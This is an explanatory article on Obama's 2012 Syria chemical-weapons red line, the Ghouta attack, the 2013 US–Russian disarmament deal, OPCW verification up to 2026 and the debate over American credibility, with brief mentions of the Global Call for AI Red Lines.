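# Obama's Syria chemical-weapons "red line" and what it teaches about red lines for AI

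## What was the red line, and what happened when it was crossed?

In August 2012 President Barack Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line" for the United States. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus. The United States prepared to strike Syrian government targets but held off, and on 14 September it agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) now call those limits "red lines" too, most prominently in the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025.

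A "red line" can be a threat or a prohibition. In a threat, one state publicly warns that it will respond, perhaps with force, if another does a stated thing. A prohibition is a limit that many parties agree nobody may cross, with or without a stated penalty. AI campaigners usually mean a prohibition. A threat like Obama's is an attempt at deterrence, which means discouraging an action by threatening consequences. Deterrence depends on credibility, or how far the target believes the state will carry out the threat.

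The Syrian conflict began in March 2011 and grew into a civil war between President Bashar al-Assad's government and a fragmented armed opposition. The government held a large chemical arsenal that included sarin, a nerve agent that makes victims struggle to breathe, salivate, convulse and lose consciousness. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using such weapons, but Syria had not joined it. Farley's fact-check *Obama’s Blurry Red Line* (2013) notes that Syria had, in 1968, acceded to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. Syria was therefore already barred from using them in war before Obama said anything.

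### The words of August 2012

Obama gave the warning in answer to a reporter's question, not in a prepared speech. According to the White House transcript, he dropped in on a press briefing on 20 August 2012, opened with Medicare, and took questions on the election campaign and Afghanistan. Chuck Todd then asked whether he envisaged using the US military in Syria, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe. Obama answered that he had not ordered military engagement so far, but that "a red line for us" was when "we start seeing a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would change his "calculus". Moments later he repeated the point and added that his government had warned every player in the region of "enormous consequences".

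Obama's warning was less specific than people tend to remember. "A whole bunch" suggests that a small amount might be tolerated, but he mentioned no quantity when he repeated the warning. The warning covered moving the weapons as well as using them, because he was also worried about them reaching "the wrong people". He did not say who would determine whether Syria had used them, or what standard of proof would apply. He threatened "enormous consequences" but named none, and saying that his calculus would change did not commit him to any particular response.

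Most listeners heard a threat of force, with reason, since Todd had asked about the military. Greenberg's *In Context* (2013), a review of the statements for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, interprets the line as the point at which military force could come into play. "Could" is accurate, because Obama had tied the possibility of force to chemical weapons but kept the decision for himself.

### The first tests, spring 2013

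On 19 March 2013, a rocket struck Khan al-Assal, a government-held district near Aleppo. The Syrian government blamed the rebels and asked the United Nations to investigate, then resisted letting the inspectors look anywhere else. On 25 April, the White House wrote to Senators John McCain and Carl Levin that US intelligence agencies believed "with varying degrees of confidence" that the government had used sarin on a small scale. The agencies had physiological samples from people exposed to sarin, but no clear record of who had held the samples since they were collected, so they could not confirm how the exposure had happened.

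An unnamed official explained the letter to reporters that day, in a call that the White House transcribed. The official said intelligence assessments were not enough "given our own history" with such assessments on weapons of mass destruction, plainly alluding to Iraq in 2003. The public case had to be "airtight". The official then restated the red line, saying it was crossed "when we firmly establish that there has been chemical weapons use". This added a requirement of proof to the 2012 line, which had been triggered by use alone, and the simplest way to get proof was an inspection that the Syrian government could refuse. A reporter asked whether anybody could meet such a standard during a civil war. The official thought it was possible with help from allies and the Syrian opposition.

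The Christian Science Monitor's *White House all but sure Syria used chemical weapons* reported that McCain told CNN the letter gave the president "an out". Brookings' *The Blurry Red Line*, a commentary from the same spring, argued that haggling over whether, how and to what extent Syria had crossed lines undermined the idea of a red line. It also objected on moral grounds that drawing the line at chemical weapons implied that killing 70,000 Syrians by ordinary means had not crossed one. The administration's caution is easy to defend after Iraq, but waiting for airtight proof before acting on a threat gives the target time to carry on.

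The finding became firmer on 13 June, when *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* announced "high confidence" that the Assad government had used sarin and other chemical weapons on a small scale several times in the past year, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. Laboratory tests had found sarin exposure in several people, though Rhodes acknowledged that a positive test could not show who had released the sarin. Rhodes wrote that the president had said the use of chemical weapons would change his calculus, "and it has".

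The United States said it would give the opposition more support, including direct support to its military command. In the White House's *On-the-Record Conference Call by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*, Rhodes confirmed that this included military support but would not list what it would provide. When reporters asked about a no-fly zone, he said that the president had made no decision to pursue one, that it would bring "great and open-ended costs", and that it was hard to help from the air when government forces, rebels and civilians were mixed together. By the administration's own account, Syria had crossed the line months before Ghouta, and the American response had stopped well short of a strike.

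### Ghouta

A UN team under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström reached Damascus on 18 August 2013 to investigate Khan al-Assal and two other sites. Early on 21 August, rockets hit Zamalka and Ein Tarma, east of the city, and Moadamiyah, to the south-west. The inspectors wrote in their report to the United Nations (2013) that the air was cooling, which keeps a heavy gas near the ground and lets it sink into the lower parts of buildings, where many people were sheltering. Three hospitals took in about 3,600 patients in under three hours.

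Counts of the dead differed by a factor of five. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. toll for Syria higher than others’* and the Associated Press compared them at the time:

| Who counted | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,429, including at least 426 children | Intelligence, medical staff, witnesses, videos and social media; exact method secret |
| France | At least 281, perhaps as many as 1,500 | Videos for the lower figure, a model of the attack for the higher |
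| Britain | At least 350 | Intelligence estimate issued a few days before the American one |
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | 502 | Deaths the group had confirmed |
| Syrian National Coalition (opposition) | At least 1,460 | A claimed total, with a list of 395 names |

Much of the gap arises because the low figures count only deaths that somebody could confirm, while the high ones try to cover everyone. France's analysis alone produced one figure of each kind, and they were far apart. The American figure is harder to classify because it is as precise as a body count but has no published method. The analyst Anthony Cordesman called it "absurdly over-precise", and the Observatory's director suspected that it came from a US-backed part of the opposition, though American officials denied relying on any single group. Obama himself spoke of "well over 1,000" dead.

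The number mattered because the administration based part of its case on scale. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the earlier attacks had led to lethal aid for the rebels but no thought of direct military action, whereas this attack was "a much larger scale of use". Obama's 2012 phrase, a "whole bunch", had not specified an amount. The response to this attack gave a rough indication of it, but Syria could only have learned the amount by exceeding it.

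The administration assigned responsibility much faster than it had in April. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), published on 30 August, expressed high confidence that the Syrian government had carried out the attack. Satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports on social media. Chemical weapons personnel had worked in the suburb of Adra for the three days before the attack, and the United States had intercepted communications in which a senior official confirmed that chemical weapons had been used. The assessment also suggested a motive, the government's frustration at failing to clear rebels from the suburbs with conventional weapons. All of this was still intelligence, which had not been enough by itself four months earlier, but this time there were also thousands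 of patients and a hundred videos, which presumably made the difference.

A sniper attacked the UN inspectors' convoy on 26 August. They had only two hours in Moadamiyah that day, and five and a half hours in the eastern suburbs on 28 and 29 August. They took 30 environmental samples and diagnosed 36 survivors, and blood and urine tests showed that almost all of them had been exposed to sarin. On 16 September, two days after the agreement to disarm Syria, the inspectors reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets containing sarin had been used.

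Their mandate covered whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. According to The Moscow Times (2013), Human Rights Watch traced the rocket trajectories in the report back to a base of the Republican Guard, the force that Assad's brother Maher ran. That inference is shaky, because Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol later calculated that the rockets flew only about two kilometres, too short a range for a launch from the heart of government territory. Government troops had, however, been operating that close to the impact sites. Russia continued to blame the opposition, while the British, French, German and Israeli governments all agreed with Washington.

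### From a planned strike to an offer

Britain had planned to join the strike. On 29 August Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to agree that the attack might require a military response. Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), the official record, shows that before British forces could act, the motion required the inspectors to report, the Security Council to have a chance to act, and the Commons to vote again. Cameron conceded that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion. He also told members that British intelligence counted at least 14 earlier, smaller chemical attacks by the Syrian government. When a member asked why he had waited until now, Cameron answered that the latest attack was much larger, and that he could hardly be guilty of both rushing and waiting.

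The Labour opposition wanted "compelling evidence" of Assad's responsibility and an actual Security Council vote. Its amendment failed by 332 votes to 220, and the government's motion then failed by 285 to 272, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). Because the House had passed neither, Cameron could have argued that it had not ruled out force, but he chose to treat the result as a refusal, saying, "I get that."

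Two days later, in the White House Rose Garden, Obama announced that the United States should strike and that he would first ask Congress to authorise it. The operation would be limited, with no American troops on the ground (White House, *President Obama Speaks on Syria*, 2013). He said he believed he had "the authority to carry out this military action" without Congress (Good Morning America, 2013), but he thought the country would be stronger for the debate. Congress was on holiday until 9 September.

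At a press conference in Stockholm on 4 September, a reporter asked Obama whether he needed a strike to preserve his credibility. Obama replied, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line." He said the world did so when governments representing 98 percent of its population agreed to ban chemical weapons, and that Congress did so when it ratified that treaty and passed the Syria Accountability Act of 2003. He added that the credibility of the international community, America and Congress was on the line, not his own.

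This moved the phrase from its first sense to its second. In 2012 Obama had spoken of a line "for us", in answer to a question about the American military. In Stockholm he was describing a prohibition set by many countries, so failing to uphold it would be everyone's failure. He had grounds for this, since the prohibition was real. Greenberg also points out that Obama never denied using the phrase and had been calling chemical weapons a "game-changer" for the whole international community since April. Rhodes had also combined the two senses in June, when he presented the American red line as a consequence of the international norm.

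But neither the treaty nor the Act contains the threat of military action. The Convention directs its members to bring grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where Russia and China had repeatedly vetoed action against Assad. The Act provides for economic sanctions. Farley concluded that Obama himself decided to tie American military involvement to chemical weapons, and that seems right. The 98 percent figure was also awkward, since Syria was among the few countries outside the Convention.

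The appeal to a common norm did not win many votes. Two days later, at the G20 summit in St Petersburg, Obama acknowledged that the public opposed a strike and said that intervening in Rwanda would probably not have polled well either (Time, *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)*). Senate leaders filed a resolution authorising force the same day, but many legislators opposed it and it never reached a final vote.

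The alternative to an attack came from a remark that Secretary of State John Kerry does not seem to have meant as an offer. In London on 9 September, a reporter asked whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said that Assad could hand over "every single bit" of his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to do it. Within hours, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed that Syria place its weapons under international control and have them destroyed. Syria accepted on 10 September, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote.

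Since 2012 the American threat had been meant to stop Syria from using chemical weapons, but now the United States was using it to press Syria to give them up. Strategists call this compellence, which means using a threat to make someone do something or undo what they have done. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating the Syrian arsenal, and Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

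## What did the disarmament deal remove, and what did it miss?

The deal removed all the chemicals Syria declared for its weapons programme, about 1,300 tonnes. It missed anything Syria did not declare, and it could do little about chlorine, an industrial chemical that government forces were soon dropping on towns.

### The timetable

The framework gave Syria one week to list its chemical agents, munitions and facilities. The United States and Russia wanted Syria to destroy its production equipment by November 2013 and the whole arsenal to be gone by mid-2014. This schedule was unusually fast. The United States took from 1990 to 2023 to destroy its own, much larger stockpile.

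The work went to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance with the Convention. On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, turned the framework into deadlines, and the UN Security Council endorsed them the same day in Resolution 2118. Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW at the time, later backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

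Syria declared about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents and their main ingredients, about 290 tonnes of other chemicals, and some 1,230 empty munitions. It kept most of its sarin as separate ingredients, to be mixed shortly before use. The early deadlines went well and the later ones slipped:

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Syria lists its weapons | 21 September 2013 | Syria sent the list on time |
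| Inspectors visit every declared site | 27 October 2013 | They reached 21 of 23 sites; fighting kept them from the other two |
| Syria disables its production equipment | 1 November 2013 | The OPCW confirmed this on 31 October |
| The most dangerous chemicals leave Syria | 31 December 2013 | The first load left on 7 January 2014 |
| The other chemicals for export leave | 5 February 2014 | The last load left on 23 June 2014 |
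| Destruction ends | 30 June 2014 | The work at sea ended in August 2014, the work on land in January 2016 |

Syrian workers disabled the equipment with cutting torches and angle grinders while inspectors watched. Moving the chemicals was harder because the army had to truck them through a war zone to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected them under naval escort. By the end of January 2014, only about 4 percent of the most dangerous chemicals had left Syria. The Syrian government blamed the delay on dangerous roads and asked for more protective equipment, while the American delegate to the OPCW said that Syria already had what it needed and was stalling.

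No country would take the most dangerous chemicals on its own soil, and Albania refused after street protests. The United States therefore equipped a ship, the *Cape Ray*, with two units that broke the chemicals down by mixing them with water and other reagents. In the summer of 2014 its crew neutralised about 600 tonnes in the Mediterranean, including Syria's mustard agent and the main ingredient of its sarin. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States dealt with the resulting waste and the remaining chemicals.

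### The list and the programme

In July 2014 Kerry said on American television that the deal had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out. That was true of the weapons Syria had declared, but nobody outside the Syrian government knew what share of the arsenal those were.

Verification under the Convention starts from what a state declares. Inspectors go to the declared sites, check the list against what they find, then seal it and watch its destruction. They can do all of that conclusively. But to confirm that the list is complete, they would have to show that nothing is hidden elsewhere in the country, and for that they depend on records, samples and interviews that the government can withhold.

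The 2013 decision gave the inspectors the unusual power to visit any site that another member state named as part of the programme. But some government first had to know of the site and be willing to reveal that it knew. The inspectors also relied on the Syrian authorities for safe passage.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to look for gaps in Syria's declaration, and it found many. According to the OPCW's monthly report for May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and all the chemicals removed in 2014 had been destroyed. Yet the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". Inspectors had raised 26 problems since 2014, and 19 remained open, involving large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. Syria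 had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the weapons programme.

### A penalty that needed another vote

In Resolution 2118, the Security Council also decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. Chapter VII is the part of the UN Charter that covers sanctions and the use of force.

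The clause named no specific measure, though it reads like an automatic penalty. To impose any measure, the Council would have to pass a second resolution with at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia, a permanent member and Assad's most powerful protector, could block the response to a Syrian violation and had strong reasons to doubt or excuse one.

The Western governments knew the resolution's enforcement terms were weak when they voted for it. They had wanted stronger wording, but Russia had refused anything automatic, and the likely alternative was no resolution. They did get legally binding obligations and Russian support for the removal, which probably did more to get the chemicals out of Syria than a stronger clause that Russia resented would have done. The concession mattered little while Syria was mainly being asked to hand over what it had declared, but much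 more once the attacks resumed.

### Chlorine and sarin again

Reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, before all of Syria's declared chemicals had been shipped out. Syria was allowed to keep chlorine for civilian uses such as treating water, but the Convention treats any toxic chemical used to hurt people as a chemical weapon. Every country needs chlorine, so inspectors can't eliminate the supply as they can with sarin. The ban on using it as a weapon therefore depends much more on whether anyone will punish violations.

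The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission. Like the UN team at Ghouta, it could say whether an attack had happened but could not assign blame. In March 2015 the Security Council condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon and repeated its threat of Chapter VII measures. That August the Council created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to name those responsible, and Russia voted in favour.

In 2016 the Mechanism attributed three chlorine attacks from 2014 and 2015 to government forces. Witnesses had seen helicopters drop the devices, and the investigators found no sign that any opposition group flew helicopters. They also blamed the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard agent. Britain, France and the United States then proposed sanctions on Syrian officials and organisations connected with chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed the proposal on 28 February 2017, so the Council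 imposed nothing, even though investigators it had appointed had found the kind of violation that Resolution 2118 described.

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in north-west Syria. The Mechanism concluded that October that the Syrian government was responsible. Its best evidence came from the disarmament itself. Laboratories found the same distinctive impurities in sarin from the town and in the ingredients Syria had handed over in 2014, and judged that the sarin had most likely come from Syria's original stockpile. The crater was also consistent with a bomb dropped from the air. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town and could not fully account for the samples. The investigators had not gone because the area was too dangerous, but samples that the Syrian government itself supplied also contained sarin.

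Russia had vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate two days before that report came out. It vetoed two more attempts in November, and the Mechanism closed.

The OPCW's member states then moved the work to a forum where no state had a veto. In June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation its own Investigation and Identification Team. The team bases its findings on "reasonable grounds" to believe, a lower standard than a criminal court requires. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Abdulghany's article for the Syrian Network for Human Rights, describes the team's first report, from April 2020. The team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once on Al-Lataminah, a town in Hama province, within a week in March 2017. The chlorine attack hit the town's hospital.

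The most disputed case is Douma, near Damascus, where chlorine killed 43 people on 7 April 2018. In January 2023 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of the gas on apartment buildings. It relied on damage to the cylinders and the buildings, models of how the gas spread, chemical samples and witnesses. Critics point to a leaked assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson, who thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. The team found nothing concrete to support the theory of a staged attack. Henderson's doubts deserved an answer, and the 2023 report gives a fairly detailed one, though people who distrust the OPCW have not accepted it.

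The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets after the Khan Shaykhun attack and again, with Britain and France, after the Douma attack. The collective response came much later, in July 2020, when the OPCW's Executive Council reasoned that if Syria had used sarin in 2017, it could not have declared everything in 2013. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Al-Lataminah attacks, declare everything else it still held, and settle the open questions about its original list. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15 to take away its rights to vote in the OPCW, stand for election to the Council and hold office.

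Seven years after the first chlorine reports, Syria lost its vote in the organisation it had been obstructing. The penalty was mild compared with the sanctions or force threatened in Resolution 2118, but Russia could not veto it.

It is hard to say how much harm the deal prevented. No later attack killed nearly as many people as Ghouta, and the government mostly used chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin. An obvious explanation is that it had lost 600 tonnes of its most dangerous chemicals. But it may also have feared American strikes, and it may have needed sarin less once Russian aircraft joined the war in 2015.

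### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025) refers to "11 years of obstruction by the former regime". From March 2025, OPCW teams visited suspected sites, took samples and interviewed scientists from the old programme. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Syrian officials handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents in January 2026 alone. Samples from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another site showed signs of nerve agents.

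The new access also helped the investigators work out who was responsible for chemical attacks. In January 2026 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

The government's cooperation did not solve every problem. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the government to leave them in place. When a team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that might have come from the cylinders. The government opened an investigation, but any evidence the cylinders held about the old programme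 is probably lost.

The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors working with the Syrian authorities found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at sites in the centre and north of the country. The discovery confirmed that the 2013 list was incomplete, which had long been disputed. On 15 June Syria added weapons, materials and facilities to its declaration.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete everything demanded in 2020 first, but 19 of the 26 old problems were still open. Abdulghany explains that in November 2025 the member states had created an exception that let the Council take account of progress. The exception was understandable, because the suspension was a penalty for concealment by a government that no longer existed, and the new government was opening the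 sites. Syria still has to meet the original demands, and the decision does not affect the criminal liability of anyone who ordered the attacks.

That August, inspectors verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 3 September that this was the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in The Algemeiner, adds that the bombs belonged to the category for unfilled munitions and related equipment, so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no chemical agent. Nakamitsu also reported the discovery of another production facility and of a chemical used to make nerve agents.

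*Al-Saleh*, by Attal (2026) for the state news agency, SANA, reports that Syria's minister for emergencies, Raed al-Saleh, told the OPCW's annual conference on 23 November that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under the organisation's supervision. The claim is plausible, since the May finds included rockets, but its only source appears to be a government that wants the OPCW to close the file. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, addressed the conference the next day. SANA's account of her speech, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), mentions the 42 bombs and some suspected weapons equipment found in early November, but no missile.

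## Did stepping back damage American credibility?

Stepping back probably did some damage to American credibility, mainly with Assad and with allies such as France. There is much less evidence for the most serious charge, that it encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later. Stepping back also led to a deal that removed chemical weapons that American missiles could not have destroyed safely.

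*The Obama Doctrine* (Goldberg, 2016), an Atlantic article based on interviews with the president, opens with two rival descriptions of 30 August 2013, the day before Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorize a strike on Syria. It was either the day a "feckless" president ended America's time as the indispensable superpower, or the day a "sagacious" one looked into a Middle Eastern abyss and stepped back.

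### The charge that the threat was empty

Critics argue that when a president threatens force and then holds back, others take the next warning less seriously. The historian Daniel Pipes, in Middle East Forum's *What Syrian Chemical Weapons Reveal about Obama*, calls Obama a "paper tiger" and asks how he would handle Moscow, Beijing or Tehran if he would not confront "the weakling in Damascus".

Frederic Hof, a former State Department adviser on Syria, makes a better version of the argument in the Atlantic Council's *Russia and Risk*, because he describes a pattern rather than a single decision. In Hof's account, Putin watched Obama call on Assad to step aside but do nothing to bring that about, then leave up to a dozen smaller chemical attacks unanswered, and finally drop the promised strikes without warning his allies.

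The charge is most convincing about Assad himself, whose forces were dropping chlorine within eight months of Ghouta. But the later sarin attacks that investigators have attributed to his government date from 2017. In a review of *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf, Quillen (2026) reports that Assad thought the American threat had weakened once Obama left office. That would be odd if he had already dismissed Obama's threats in 2013. He also had much less sarin after 2013, so the gap between sarin attacks proves little by itself. Perhaps he learned only that chlorine was unlikely to provoke an American missile strike.

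An ally that has committed to an operation can lose confidence in Washington if the United States steps back, even if no enemy does. France had been preparing to strike alongside the United States when Obama decided to seek approval from Congress. In *The Thick Red Line*, Jeffrey Lewis and Bruno Tertrais describe a disorganised response that strained relations between the two countries.

### Crimea

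Russian troops took over Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, in February and March 2014. According to Reason's *Russia Didn't Invade Ukraine Because of US 'Weakness'*, Senator McCain told CNN that Putin was "emboldened" when the red line "turned pink". The columnist Marc Thiessen argued that Putin expected no real consequences in Ukraine because there had been none in Syria.

The sequence fits the theory, but that is weak evidence. Hardly anyone can ask Putin directly, so the journalist Julia Ioffe interviewed people in Moscow with access to him. The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain relays their answers in a blog post, *America's Reputation*. Igor Korotchenko, a military commentator, said nobody had seen the decision as "a moment of weakness". Fyodor Lukyanov, a foreign policy analyst, said the two crises had nothing to do with each other.

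Pfundstein Chamberlain treats this as nearly decisive, which seems too strong, because people near the Kremlin have little reason to admit that American actions influence their president's decisions. The Diplomat's *Did Obama’s ‘Red Line’ Fib Matter in the End?* (2016) is more careful. It warns that diplomats lie, and it is sceptical of the critics because they have not produced evidence that Russia, China or Iran changed course over Syria.

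The timing of Russia's move into Crimea also has a simpler explanation. In February 2014 protests drove out Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's Moscow-friendly president. The Moscow Times (2016) quotes Obama's view that Putin was responding to "a client state that was about to slip out of his grasp". Rhodes, in Miller Center's *Ben Rhodes Oral History, interview 3*, recalls that the White House had no warning, and that Russian forces already held Crimea's government buildings when it found out. Obama told his advisers that Putin cared more about Ukraine than the United States did, and knew the United States would not go to war there. But Obama said he would fight for the Baltic states, which belong to NATO.

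Obama and Rhodes have an obvious interest in this account, but other facts support it. The United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine, so there was no American military threat for Putin to doubt. Russia had also gone to war with Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and few doubted his willingness to use force.

Stepping back is more likely to have influenced what Russia did in Syria. Rhodes concedes in the Miller Center's *Ben Rhodes Oral History, interview 2* that it showed Obama was unlikely to use force against Assad. He accepts that this may have encouraged Russia and Iran to do more for Assad, since they ran less risk of meeting American forces. Russian aircraft joined the war two years later.

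### Reputation, power and interests

The dispute over Crimea stems from an older one about reputation for resolve, which is what others believe, based on a state's past conduct, about whether it will act on its threats. During the Cold War, the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that American commitments depended on one another, so giving way in one place would invite challenges elsewhere.

Daryl Press tested this idea in *Calculating Credibility*, using records of German decisions in the 1930s and of Cold War crises. He found that leaders judged a threat by whether their opponent had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, not by whether it had backed down before. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* offers a psychological reason. Leaders tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances, so they do not expect it to retreat again in different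 ones.

On this view, China would judge the credibility of an American promise to defend Japan by the strength of the US Navy and how much Japan matters to Washington. China might even see restraint in Syria as bad news, since Obama wanted to do less in the Middle East so that he could do more in the Pacific.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, argue that the sceptics looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place. A country's past conduct shapes what others think its interests are, so leaders may discuss those interests without mentioning the conduct. Once a crisis has started, leaders also learn a lot from how their opponent behaves, so reputation should matter most earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start one. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister looked at Britain's record since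 the Suez crisis of 1956 and concluded that Britain would negotiate.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had tested this using a database of military disputes between states from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and gave that episode less weight over the following ten years. They also controlled for strength, alliances, distance and how many disputes the country had recently been in.

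A country that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not done so for a decade. The increase was about 60 percent when counting only challenges from countries other than the original opponent, so onlookers seemed to learn from the retreat too, though less. A change of leader made no clear difference, but the type of dispute did. Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while backing down over something else had a far smaller effect that could have been chance.

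These are correlations, and countries that back down may be vulnerable in ways the data do not measure. But the pattern held when the researchers compared the same pairs of countries over time, which rules out some alternative explanations.

The results give less support than critics might hope to the claim that stepping back in Syria encouraged Russia to seize Crimea. Russia was an onlooker in 2013, the dispute was not about territory, and in 2014 Russia attacked Ukraine rather than the United States. It is also unclear whether the United States counts as having backed down, since Syria yielded to an American demand and the United States yielded to none. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo themselves say that the episode can be read as a sign of either irresolution or resolve.

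Pfundstein Chamberlain raises a different objection, that a believable threat can still fail. She reports in War on the Rocks that when the United States made an explicit threat to change a target's ongoing behaviour and the target refused to comply, it always carried out the threat. She excludes the red line because it was an attempt at deterrence. That record did not make later targets give in. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo stressed Saddam Hussein's belief, based on American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia, that the United States would not accept heavy casualties. In her reply, also in War on the Rocks, she says he expected the Americans to attack in 2003 and chose to resist. Both can be true, since he could have expected an invasion and doubted that the Americans would see it through.

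*Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, a more recent paper, describes growing agreement among scholars that reputations exist and attach to both states and leaders. This makes it more likely that stepping back in 2013 did some damage to American credibility, but it doesn't show that the damage was large or that it extended to Ukraine.

### What the threat won

Obama came to regard the decision to step back as a success. In NPR's *The Obama Doctrine* (2016), Goldberg summarized the president's view that wanting to prove you are willing to bomb someone is about the worst reason to do it. Obama had also rejected the idea that he looked weak. *President Obama's Message to Assad, Putin, and Khamenei* (Doran, 2014) recounts that just before Russia moved on Ukraine, Goldberg asked him whether Russia and Iran still believed he would use force, and Obama pointed to his threat to strike Syria.

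The practical case for the deal is stronger than this argument about image. Rhodes says Obama's advisers warned him that he could not bomb the chemical stockpile because that might release clouds of sarin. A strike would therefore have punished Assad but left him with the weapons. The journalist Joby Warrick, whose book is the subject of the Wilson Center's *Red Line*, argues that the deal deprived Assad of most of his nerve agents despite Syrian cheating, and may have kept them away from terrorist groups.

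Hof (2016), in *President Obama's Atlantic Interview*, accuses Obama of going on the offensive to defend a reversal, and of upholding speech without action to match. But Obama's critics and defenders often judge different things, which Bowen, Knopf and Moran separate in *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020). American attempts to deter chemical attacks failed several times, most terribly at Ghouta, but the subsequent attempt to compel Syria to disarm partly succeeded.

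Theorists usually expect threats to work better at deterring an action than at forcing a leader to meet a demand. Knopf told Middlebury, the college where he teaches, that a leader who gives in to a demand does so in public, while one who is deterred can do nothing and deny ever having planned to act.

The three scholars explain the result by looking beyond credibility to the target's motivation and its assurance of safety if it complies. They argue that the usual American approach, which they call "resolve plus bombs", neglects both. Assad used chemical weapons to stay in power, and he feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than a few days of air strikes. Obama had also called for him to go, so Assad had little reason to think that restraint would save him. He had seen Muammar Gaddafi of Libya give up his weapons programmes and then fall to rebels backed by NATO. In September 2013 Russia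 could offer Assad a way to surrender his arsenal and remain president, which Washington could not.

This explains why the same threat could fail in August and work in September. It also suggests that credibility was not the only factor, since Syria accepted the deal while Obama was visibly losing the argument in Congress. The threat still had to be believable enough to worry Russia. The deal also gave Russia a central role in Syria and protection for its ally.

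Quillen, a former intelligence analyst, finds the book's explanation a little too flexible. With three factors to choose from, the authors can always find one that fits, and they sometimes seem to infer from Assad's use of sarin that he felt threatened. Quillen also asks why Assad did not use chemical weapons in December 2024, when rebels really were closing in on the capital. The authors answer that his army was weak and collapsed too fast, which is plausible but hard to test.

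### What a strike might have done

Obama came close to striking. Rhodes says Obama wanted the UN inspectors out of Syria so that he could bomb, and is "very confident" that Obama would have done so at once if they had not been there. In the days they stayed, members of Congress demanded a vote, the British Parliament refused to take part and Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, declined to support a strike. Obama then told a few aides that one round of strikes would probably not be the last, and that he would be in a very weak position without authorisation if Assad used chemical weapons again.

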